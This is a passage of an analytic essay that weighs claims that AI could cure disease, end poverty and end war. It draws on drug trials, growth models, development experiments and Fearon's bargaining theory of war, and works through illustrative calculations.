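
AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI program for predicting the shapes of proteins, greatly sped up one early step in finding drugs. Mapping a single protein in a laboratory could take years, but AlphaFold predicted the shapes of 200 million in one year, according to CBS News. Shapes are useful because many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. In 2023 Ren Feng and colleagues at Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, used one of AlphaFold's predictions to find a molecule that attached to a possible liver-cancer target. They found it in 30 days and had to make only seven compounds. But the molecule attached about a thousand times more weakly than a good drug typically does, so it was just a starting point. Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

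Insilico's most advanced drug is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. No existing drug reverses it. The company used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that these two steps, ending with the choice of a molecule to prepare for trials, took about 18 months. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, estimates that traditional methods would have taken three to four years. The 18-month figure is the company's own, and the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about it.

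*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test of rentosertib in patients. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 people in each group. The main purpose was to check safety. In each rentosertib group, between 72 and 83 percent of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

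The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. At the highest dose this rose by an average of 98 millilitres, with a 95 percent interval from 11 to 186. On the placebo it fell by 20, with an interval from −116 to 76. For comparison, an untreated patient typically loses about 200 millilitres a year. Combining the two intervals gives a rough range for the difference between the groups:

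119 ± √(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 119 ± 130 millilitres

The range just includes zero, so the drug may have had no effect on breathing. (The 98 millilitres is a gain over the patients' own starting point, although the review that urged caution about the 18 months describes it as a gain over the placebo.) The result is encouraging for such a small trial, but results like it often disappear on further study. In 2024 Recursion, another company that uses AI, reported signs of benefit at the higher dose of a drug for abnormal blood vessels in the brain. It dropped the drug the following year when longer follow-up didn't confirm the benefit.

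Rentosertib entered phase 3 in September 2026. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites will each take part for a year, and that the study should run until the end of 2029. AI may have saved two years at the start of a process that will take about ten.

By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to full approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda, which owns the drug, reports that in two phase 3 trials with about 1,800 patients, around 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. In a separate trial, it cleared the skin completely in more than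 2.5 times as many patients as Sotyktu, an older pill, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The FDA expects to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in early 2027.

Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but weak evidence that AI can find new ways to treat disease. Sotyktu, a drug on the market since 2022, acts on the same protein, so researchers already knew that blocking that protein worked. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research doesn't want to call zasocitinib the first AI drug. Zasocitinib also controls psoriasis rather than curing it.

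Other drug candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial, Bilodeau reports. In 2023 an eczema drug from BenevolentAI proved safe in a phase 2 trial but didn't relieve the symptoms.

A 2024 analysis found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1 trials, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, only four of the ten tested did. Even at the ordinary success rate of 29 percent, at least four of ten would succeed about a third of the time. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026) gives a later figure of 45 percent, also from limited data. Ren, now Insilico's co-chief executive, has an obvious reason to claim a higher success rate for AI-developed drugs, but he told City News Service that they haven't yet shown one because too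 few have finished late trials.

### Why most drugs fail

Drugs developed with AI have so far failed less often in phase 1 but shown no clear improvement in phase 2, as we would expect if AI were better at chemistry than at human biology. A well-designed molecule is less likely to poison people, but it won't help them if its target doesn't drive the disease. Richard Harrison found that 52 percent of failures in phases 2 and 3 between 2013 and 2015 happened because the drug didn't work well enough, and 24 percent because it wasn't safe. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, said in Shanghai in 2026 that "we don't have good computer models for patients".

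In the past, drug companies got better tools but produced fewer new drugs per dollar. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, chemists learned to make and test far more molecules, and reading DNA became vastly cheaper. Scannell called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

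His team suggested several causes. A new drug must improve on the good ones doctors already have, regulators have become more cautious, and companies came to rely on quick laboratory tests that are poor guides to what happens in patients. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled the last of these causes and found that a small improvement in how well a test predicts results in people could be worth more than screening ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. An AI that only produces more molecules would therefore repeat the industry's mistake faster. The decline levelled off after about 2010, so it isn't permanent.

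### Better targets and shorter trials

Optimists can accept all this and reply that AI will improve the choice of targets too. Human genetics already offers one reliable way to do that. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. For example, people born with a faulty copy of the PCSK9 gene have low cholesterol and little heart disease, which suggested that a drug blocking the protein it makes would be safe and useful. AI is well suited to searching millions of people's genes and medical records for more such links, provided somebody has collected the records.

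AI could also help companies avoid trials that would fail. The start-up BioinvestGPT simulates trials on virtual patients. It shared its predictions for several real trials with Reuters before the results were known. KSL reports that it has been right in five of six so far. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 11 percent of the time, so this is promising but not yet convincing.

Suppose a simulator flagged 80 percent of the drugs that would fail in phase 2 and passed 80 percent of those that would succeed. If 29 of 100 drugs would succeed, the simulator would pass 23 of them and wrongly reject the other six. It would also pass 14 drugs that would fail. A company that tested only the drugs that passed would run 37 trials instead of 100, and 62 percent would succeed.

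Trials themselves could be shorter if drugs were better. Amodei argues that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, which takes a lot of patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two recovery rates, p₁ and p₂, by the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about this many patients in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

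Amodei is right that a more effective drug can be tested on fewer people. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 50 to 55 percent, a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group to detect the improvement. If it raises the rate to 90 percent, the trial needs only 17 in each group. But a trial with 17 people on the drug would probably miss a serious side effect that affects one person in 100. A very effective drug also can't shorten a trial in which patients take ten years to get worse.

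For slow diseases, researchers look for a biomarker, something they can measure early that predicts how patients will do later. Doctors can tell whether an HIV drug is working from the amount of virus in the blood, long before anyone would develop AIDS. Amodei thinks a reliable biomarker of ageing may be the most important thing needed to extend lifespan, because otherwise each experiment would take decades. But choosing the wrong biomarker can be expensive. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood that researchers have linked to heart disease. In September 2026 the company announced that the drug hadn't reduced major heart attacks or strokes. This was the trial that BioinvestGPT got wrong.

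Regulators can remove some delays without accepting weaker evidence, for example by reviewing results as they arrive. In autumn 2026, American health officials announced measures to speed up trials, and one said the measures could create a path for using predictive AI. Governments can make such reforms without a superintelligence, and the reforms would help drugs from any source.

### Cures that don't reach people

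Many people die of diseases that doctors already know how to cure. A six-month course of antibiotics cures most tuberculosis, and three days of pills cure most malaria if patients get them in time. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that tuberculosis still killed 1.23 million people in 2024 and malaria killed about 610,000, most of them young children in Africa. Together the two diseases cause about 3 percent of all deaths. Most deaths come from conditions such as heart disease and cancer, where new science could help a great deal.

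About 10.7 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2024, but health services recorded only 8.3 million new cases. The other 2.4 million went undiagnosed or unreported. AI can help find some of them by reading chest X-rays in places without a radiologist, and it may help design drugs for resistant strains. But someone has to bring an X-ray machine to the patient and keep the clinic stocked through six months of treatment. Amodei acknowledges that whether infectious diseases disappear worldwide depends on poverty and inequality.

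Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The English doctor Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but in 1967 the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people. That year the WHO began an intensified campaign. Its workers had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that used only a quarter of the usual dose.

The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in every affected country. When the American doctor William Foege ran short of vaccine in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, his team vaccinated the people around each known case instead, and the outbreaks stopped. This strategy made the same vaccine go much further, which is a clear example of high returns to intelligence. But it worked because many people went looking for cases, including more than 100,000 health workers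 who searched from house to house in India. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it during the Cold War. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, 181 years after Jenner's test.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It lived only in people, its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccination protected someone for years. Malaria and tuberculosis are harder to eradicate because mosquitoes carry malaria, and around a quarter of the world's people have caught tuberculosis bacteria, most without ever becoming ill.

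The common cold is harder in another way, because more than 200 viruses cause it. This is partly why FutureSearch's AI forecaster put the chance of halving American respiratory infections by 2040 at 7 percent. Astral Codex Ten reported estimates of 8.8 percent from a second AI and 5 to 10 percent from a human superforecaster. According to FutureSearch's forecast, the philanthropists who want to end these infections have less than $500 million and expect to need at least five to seven years to bring a product to market, and halving colds in 14 years "without transformative AI acceleration" would be extraordinarily hard. But the question didn't rule out such acceleration, so the 7 percent should already allow for the chance that AI of the kind Amodei imagines arrives in time to help.

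## Whether it could end poverty

In his 2022 essay, Russell estimates what it would take to end poverty by raising everyone on Earth, sustainably, to a living standard that people in a rich country would call respectable. He takes this, somewhat arbitrarily, to be the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year.

He then works out the net present value of that extra income, which is the sum that would be worth as much today as all the future payments together. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $1.05 next year is worth $1 now, and payments further away are worth less still. A yearly payment that continues forever is worth one year's payment divided by the discount rate:

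$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13.5 quadrillion

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. The value falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the gains arrive gradually over ten years, and to $6.8 quadrillion if they arrive gradually over twenty.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate, particularly if general-purpose AI takes a long time to arrive:

| Discount rate | Value if the gains start now | Value if they start in 25 years |
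|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $33.7 quadrillion | $20.5 quadrillion |
| 3 percent | $22.5 quadrillion | $10.7 quadrillion |
| 5 percent | $13.5 quadrillion | $4.0 quadrillion |
| 7 percent | $9.6 quadrillion | $1.8 quadrillion |

Russell's calculation also assumes that without AI, output would stay at $76 trillion forever. If output would have grown by 3 percent a year anyway, it would reach $750 trillion in about 77 years. Counting only the extra income before then gives roughly $12 quadrillion at his discount rate, so allowing for growth changes the answer less than the choice of rate does. Even the smallest figure in the table is far more than anyone has spent on AI. But the calculation gives the value of reaching the goal and doesn't account for how likely that is.

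The last tenfold rise in average income took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and needed railways, electricity, computers and many other inventions. Russell says the next tenfold rise wouldn't need further revolutionary technologies, because general-purpose AI could use existing knowledge more effectively and on a larger scale. A village that wanted a bridge wouldn't have to find engineers, contractors and subcontractors, since one system would have all their skills. But the AI itself would be revolutionary, and so would the dexterous robots he imagines doing the building.

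He says everyone could have such help in principle, "politics and economics aside". But he writes that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology, and that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. His goal also requires a very equal world, since $750 trillion is roughly $95,000 for every person alive. If everyone's income simply rose tenfold, someone living on $2 a day would have $20, which is still poor by American standards.

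### Amodei's hopes for poor countries

Amodei is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease. Output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries' economies would grow by 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. If the population stayed the same, sub-Saharan Africa's output per person would rise to about $12,400 in ten years, close to China's level today, and to $75,000 in 20 years.

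He is hopeful mainly because many countries have already gone from poor to rich, and he thinks the decisions involved benefited greatly from intelligence. But corruption makes countries poorer, poverty encourages more corruption, and people may distrust treatments that work. He also doubts that AI could solve the problem Hayek described, of running an economy without the knowledge scattered among its members. Even if it could, he doesn't think governments should hand over economic policy to it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to him that companies such as Walmart and Uber may already understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

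More recently Amodei has called India almost a perfect case study for AI-driven growth, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India*. India has many skilled engineers and a lot of catching up to do. Many of the poorest countries have far fewer skilled engineers.

### How fast economies might grow

Reaching Russell's goal in ten years would require world output to grow by about 26 percent a year. Reaching it in twenty would require about 12 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would take more than a century. Economists disagree widely about which of these rates AI makes plausible.

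Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He multiplied the share of American work that AI could affect (about 20 percent), the share of that work companies could profitably automate within ten years (23 percent), and the average saving in costs (14.4 percent):

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, would therefore rise by only 0.66 percent over the decade. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points every year. Such estimates are very sensitive to their inputs, which are multiplied together, so doubling all three would make the result eight times as large. Acemoglu based his figure for savings on early experiments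 with chatbots, and he left out any new science that AI might produce.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, expects much larger effects but thinks they will take decades. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he points out that average American income has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that period without changing the rate for long. New ideas get harder to find, so each great invention may only have kept growth from slowing, and AI could do the same.

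His other reason for caution is what he calls weak links. A company that does most of its tasks brilliantly can still fail because it does one badly. The Brookings model uses the same idea. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, the gains follow Amdahl's law, with shares of the economy in place of shares of time. Software is 2 percent of the economy, so an unlimited supply of it would make people only about 2 percent richer. Unlimited output of 99 percent of all tasks would make them 100 times as rich, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

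Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. To fit the model to history, they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They also warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

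Others expect growth to explode much sooner. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as the world economy growing more than 30 percent a year. He argues that growth accelerated for most of the last 10,000 years because extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because a richer economy could always build more of them.

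Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* simulates world growth of 12 percent once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because the author expects earlier automation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when machines will be able to do the last tasks that only people can do now. Jones accepts that incomes could become enormous after that.

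The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss the prospect of double-digit growth within the next decade, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years, which is nearly Russell's goal, would take growth of 16.6 percent a year. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* reports that in Anthropic's scenarios, American output in 2030 is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI if the change is substantial, and 32.4 percent higher if it is extreme.

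Official statistics have not settled the argument. American output per hour grew by more than 2 percent in 2025, against an average of about 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth may be an early effect of AI, but productivity grew faster still around 2000 and then slowed again. Building data centres also adds to output directly, whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. By late 2026, no large economy was growing at close to the rates in the forecasts of explosive growth.

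### Trials in poor countries

National statistics show little about whether AI helps poor people, but a few randomised trials have tested this directly. In Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 people who ran small businesses, such as farms, restaurants and clothes shops. Half of them could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions on WhatsApp. The other half received standard business guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School's *AI widening gap between high and low performers*. The researchers tracked revenues and profits for about two and a half months.

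On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But the published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses already doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse because of it, while those already doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. If one shop earned twice as much as another beforehand, these changes would leave it earning more than two and a half times as much.

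In a 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners lost money because they asked about harder problems. In the final paper, they find no such difference in the questions or the advice, and conclude that the two groups chose different advice to follow. Weaker owners more often cut prices or bought advertising, which can raise costs without fixing what is wrong with the business. These results call for caution because the explanation changed and the 15 percent gain comes from only part of the sample. But the adviser cost a few dollars per person, so a version that helped weaker owners even slightly could be worth having.

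A trial in Nigeria had more encouraging results. In 2024 Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank ran after-school English lessons for first-year senior secondary students in Benin City. For six weeks the students used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of students who weren't offered the lessons, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The researchers equated the overall gains with 1.5 to 2 years of schooling, partly because students there learn so little in an ordinary year.

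The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of more teaching. Students who were already doing well gained most, as in Kenya. The AI's design also affects how much students learn. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 later scored 17 percent worse on an exam taken without it than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

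Farmers may benefit from AI without having to judge a chatbot's advice. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, who need to know when to plant. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) cites earlier research in which weather forecasts sent by text message raised yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66 percent. AI could also speed up the breeding of crops that survive heat and drought.

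No one has shown that any of these projects can make a country rich. Rethink Priorities compares them with M-Pesa, the Kenyan system for sending money by mobile phone, which reduced poverty and helped families through emergencies. The evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker, since most people used it to make payments rather than to invest.

### Is poverty a shortage of intelligence?

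The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. By that standard, a little over 800 million people, about one in ten, were extremely poor in 2025. Estimating the cost of giving them the money they lack is one way to test whether they are poor because nobody is clever enough to help them.

In 2025 Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues estimated this from household surveys in 23 countries, where about half of the world's extremely poor people live. Cutting the poverty rate there to 1 percent with direct payments would cost about $170 billion a year. For the whole world, the researchers put the cost of roughly ending extreme poverty at 0.3 percent of global output. World output is about $110 trillion, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), so that is

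0.003 × $110 trillion = $330 billion a year

More intelligence would help reduce poverty. Governments don't know exactly who is poor or by how much, so they would have to pay many people too much. With perfect information, the same reduction in poverty would cost less than a fifth as much, or about $60 billion. Machines can supply some of this information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used satellite images and phone records to choose who should receive emergency payments.

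But even the wasteful version is affordable. Rich countries gave a little over $200 billion in foreign aid in 2024, most of it for other purposes, and several have since made cuts. On these estimates, the money exists and people already know how to send it, so a shortage of intelligence can't be the main reason extreme poverty continues. The transfers would still have to reach people in war zones and in countries whose governments don't want them, and somebody would have to pay for them every year.

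People just above the line are also very poor. Pritchett, in *Why “poverty” at low-bar poverty lines can no longer be the goal*, objects that the World Bank's line was always unreasonably low. Reaching Russell's much higher standard would take sustained growth, and the case that intelligence would help is stronger there. Open Philanthropy's *Economic growth in low and middle income countries* reports that China's growth lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty, three quarters of the worldwide fall over 40 years. In South Korea, output per person rose from $67 in 1953 to $33,000 in 2020, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*. South Korea's government bet on manufacturing for export. Similar bets by other governments failed, and a better adviser might have helped them.

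But Korea's methods have been public for decades, and many rulers have chosen not to copy them. A president who stays in power by handing out import licences to his friends has something to lose from opening the economy, however sound the advice. Even if AI makes a tax office more efficient, it can't make a government collect taxes from its own supporters. Rethink Priorities also notes that Korean and Taiwanese officials worked closely with business while keeping some independence from it, and that the trust this required took decades to build.

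AI may also make bad governments more secure. If AI surveillance makes it easier to suppress critics, rulers have less need to win people over with schools and roads. Demand for the minerals used in computers also brings money to governments that don't depend on their citizens' work. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies most of the world's cobalt but is still one of the poorest countries. After Myanmar's coup in 2021, a boom in rare-earth mining helped pay for the new regime.

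More than half of the extremely poor live in countries affected by conflict or instability. The World Bank put the number of extremely poor people in these countries at 421 million in 2025. Even an excellent development plan may have to wait there until the fighting stops.

### Who would receive the gains

Suppose AI does make the richest economies grow very fast. Poor countries could grow faster too and still fall further behind. In 1800 output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and it is now about a twenty-fifth. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expects AI to open a similar gap much more quickly, because a country that adopts a technology ten years late is ten years of growth behind. When rich countries grow by 2 percent a year, ten years is a difference of

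1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 times

but at 18 percent, the rate the funder assumes for a fully automated economy, it is

1.18¹⁰ ≈ 5.2 times

In its main scenario, incomes in poor countries after 25 years are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. The lost income has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion.

The delay would come partly from low wages in poor countries. In the funder's example, a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year to own and run. A worker in Seattle costs $65,000, so the robot saves an employer there $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker costs $2,000, so an employer would lose $48,000 by using the same robot. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates, have less reliable electricity, and do more farming and mining, which AI cannot yet automate as easily as office work.

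The prediction depends on strong assumptions. If robots remain clumsy, AI will automate mostly office work, and poor countries with many young workers could specialise in physical work. If rapid growth in rich countries is temporary, other countries will eventually catch up. Technologies also get cheaper. Amodei notes that mobile phones began as a luxury and spread to most of the world within a few decades. Even in the funder's scenario, AI eventually makes poor countries much richer than they are now. Extreme poverty could therefore end while inequality between countries grows.

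Cheap labour has also been the usual way for countries to escape poverty. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* describes how countries industrialise in stages, starting with making clothes. Korea moved from textiles to heavy industry and then to electronics, learning skills and earning foreign currency at each stage. If robots in rich countries can sew shirts more cheaply, the next country may have no first stage open to it. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that automation could reverse developing countries' gains from world trade over the past half century. Call centres and other services are an alternative to factories, but AI threatens those jobs too.

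The robot example suggests that this may take some time. The $50,000 machine would have to become 25 times cheaper before it cost less than a worker in Lilongwe. If its cost halved every three years, that would take

3 × log₂(25) ≈ 14 years

A country could build a lot of industry in 14 years, though Korea took about three times as long to move from basic to advanced industry. Investors may also hesitate to build a clothing factory that robots are likely to undercut before it has paid for itself.

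Whoever owns the machines may not receive most of the new income, because competition could make AI very cheap. Jones points out that computers are now everywhere, yet the share of American output spent on them fell from about 3 percent to 2 percent over 25 years. High incomes tend to go to whoever supplies what is scarce, which might be land, minerals or work that people want other people to do. Congolese mine owners may therefore gain more than Congolese farm workers.

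Jones thinks an economy that no longer needed most workers would be so rich that governments could make everyone better off by sharing the gains, though he calls this a political question rather than an economic one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects rapid growth to bring a tax windfall that could help displaced workers, Fortune reports. Both are talking mainly about the United States. Hardly any of the world's 800 million poorest people live there, and the rest would get a share of the windfall only if American voters agreed to send it abroad.

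## Whether it could end war

In 2014, Hawking, Russell and their co-authors put war first on the list of evils they hoped to eradicate, but later versions of the claim mostly left it out. Better thinking could end war only if wars result from bad thinking. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) notes that most scholars believe leaders wanted many or most wars and thought them worth the risk and the losses.

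He argues that this still leaves a puzzle. Suppose countries A and B are arguing over a territory worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A is better off with any share above 0.5, and B is better off keeping any share above 0.3, which means letting A have up to 0.7. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 beats fighting for both. In general, both sides prefer peace if A's share, x, satisfies

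p − a < x < p + b

where p is A's chance of winning, and a and b are the costs of war to A and B. Such a range exists whenever war costs something and neither leader enjoys gambling for its own sake.

Fearon gives three reasons why countries might still fight: they have secrets and a motive to bluff, they can't trust each other to keep a bargain, or they can't divide what they both want. An AI's intelligence would help much more with some of these than with others.

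### Bluffing

Countries can miss a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. If A puts its chances at 60% and B puts its own at 70%, then even after allowing for what each would lose by fighting, A will want at least 50% of the territory and B will give up at most 40%. Fearon argues that rational governments would disagree like this only if they had different information. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had much better intelligence but couldn't use it to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat the attack.

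Governments can also misjudge how much an opponent is willing to suffer. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that it would cost B only 0.1. A can safely demand 0.7. If it demands 0.9, a reluctant B will give in but a resolute B will fight, so A can expect

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

The larger demand is better on average, so A accepts a 40 percent risk of war without making any mistake. An adviser who could correctly tell nine times out of ten whether B was reluctant or resolute would cut that risk to 4 percent, because A would fight only when the adviser mistook a resolute B for a reluctant one.

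It is harder to say where the adviser would get this information. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, having already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A machine that had read every telegram could not have told from them whether Russia was bluffing, because a bluffing Russia would have sent the same warnings. Governments can show they are serious by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but that can bring war closer.

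Satellite images and intercepted messages are harder to fake than diplomatic warnings, and AI can sort through far more of them than human analysts can. But rivals would also use AI to hide and mislead. Good intelligence also doesn't help much if it doesn't reach the leader who is deciding whether to go to war. In early 2022 American officials correctly warned in public that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway. Vladimir Putin seems to have expected a quick victory. He needed better advice more than the Americans did, but it would have helped only if he had listened to it.

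Both sides could instead confide in a neutral machine, which would recommend a deal without revealing their secrets. They would no longer risk giving away their plans, but they would still have a reason to lie to the machine. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each keep secret what a good is worth to them. They proved that, when it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no bargaining rules can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens unless an outsider adds money. Countries have a similar problem, and a cleverer mediator can't always solve it because it comes from what they are willing to reveal.

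### Promises nobody can enforce

Two countries can agree about the odds and still fight, because no court or police force can make them keep a bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.10 of the territory by fighting. A will attack unless peace gives it at least 0.65 of the territory, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.55, so any split gives at least one of them a reason to attack. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages this large are rare, but that smaller ones make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

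A more common danger arises when one country is growing stronger. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as an attempt to stop this. Suppose the disputed territory will produce income for 20 years, and war would cost each side two years' worth. A has a 30 percent chance of winning this year but a 70 percent chance from next year on. If B fights now, it can expect

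0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 years' income

If B waits, A can use its new strength to push B down to what B could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 × 19 − 2 = 3.7. Even if A gives B all the first year's income, B ends up with only 4.7, so B attacks.

Both would do better if B kept 65 percent of the income throughout. B would get 13 years' worth and A would get 7, compared with the 4 that A can expect from an immediate war. But B knows that A will have no reason to honour this agreement once A is stronger.

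AI might solve this problem through better monitoring, but not through better forecasts, because both sides already know the odds. Fearon notes that a rising country can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting or giving away the sources of its new strength, but its rival has to be able to check that it has done so. AI could compare satellite images, shipping records and electricity use every day, and might find a hidden weapons factory while it was still small. Someone would still have to act on the discovery. In 1992 international inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

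A machine could itself enforce the bargain if both countries gave it control of their weapons and neither could switch it off. It would in effect rule them both, and they would have to trust its objectives instead of each other's.

Most wars today are civil wars. Promises are especially hard to trust in these wars because a settlement usually requires rebels to give up the weapons that protect them. The political scientist Barbara Walter found that these settlements tended to fail unless an outside power guaranteed both sides' safety. An AI could draft the settlement, but guaranteeing it requires a government willing to risk its soldiers' lives.

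### Stakes that are hard to divide

In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over who should be king of Spain, a position two men couldn't share. Fearon finds this kind of explanation, that the disputed thing can't be divided, the least convincing. Governments can pay each other, bring other issues into the bargain or even draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out building contracts.

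Powell (2006) shows that there are deals both sides would prefer to war even when they can't split the prize. In the original example, a lottery that gave A a 60 percent chance of the whole territory would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so each would do 0.1 better than by fighting. But after the draw, the loser has nothing and could expect more from a war, so the two sides need a way to enforce the result.

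Mediators can sometimes find an exchange that the two sides have missed. Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967. Egypt wanted its land back, and Israel wanted to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border. Under the agreement they reached at Camp David in 1978, Egypt recovered all the land but kept its army out of the part nearest Israel. An AI system could examine thousands of possible exchanges and might find some that diplomats have overlooked. The peace between Egypt and Israel has lasted, though it has also depended on international observers and billions of dollars in American aid.

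### Leaders who want war

Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who reason badly and leaders who benefit from a war while other people suffer the harm. Good advice could help leaders who reason badly, if they took it, but it is much less use with those who benefit from war. Suppose war would keep A's leader in power, and this is worth 0.25 to him. He will now refuse any deal that gives A less than 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the territory. B won't concede more than 0.7, so an accurate adviser who served only this leader would recommend war.

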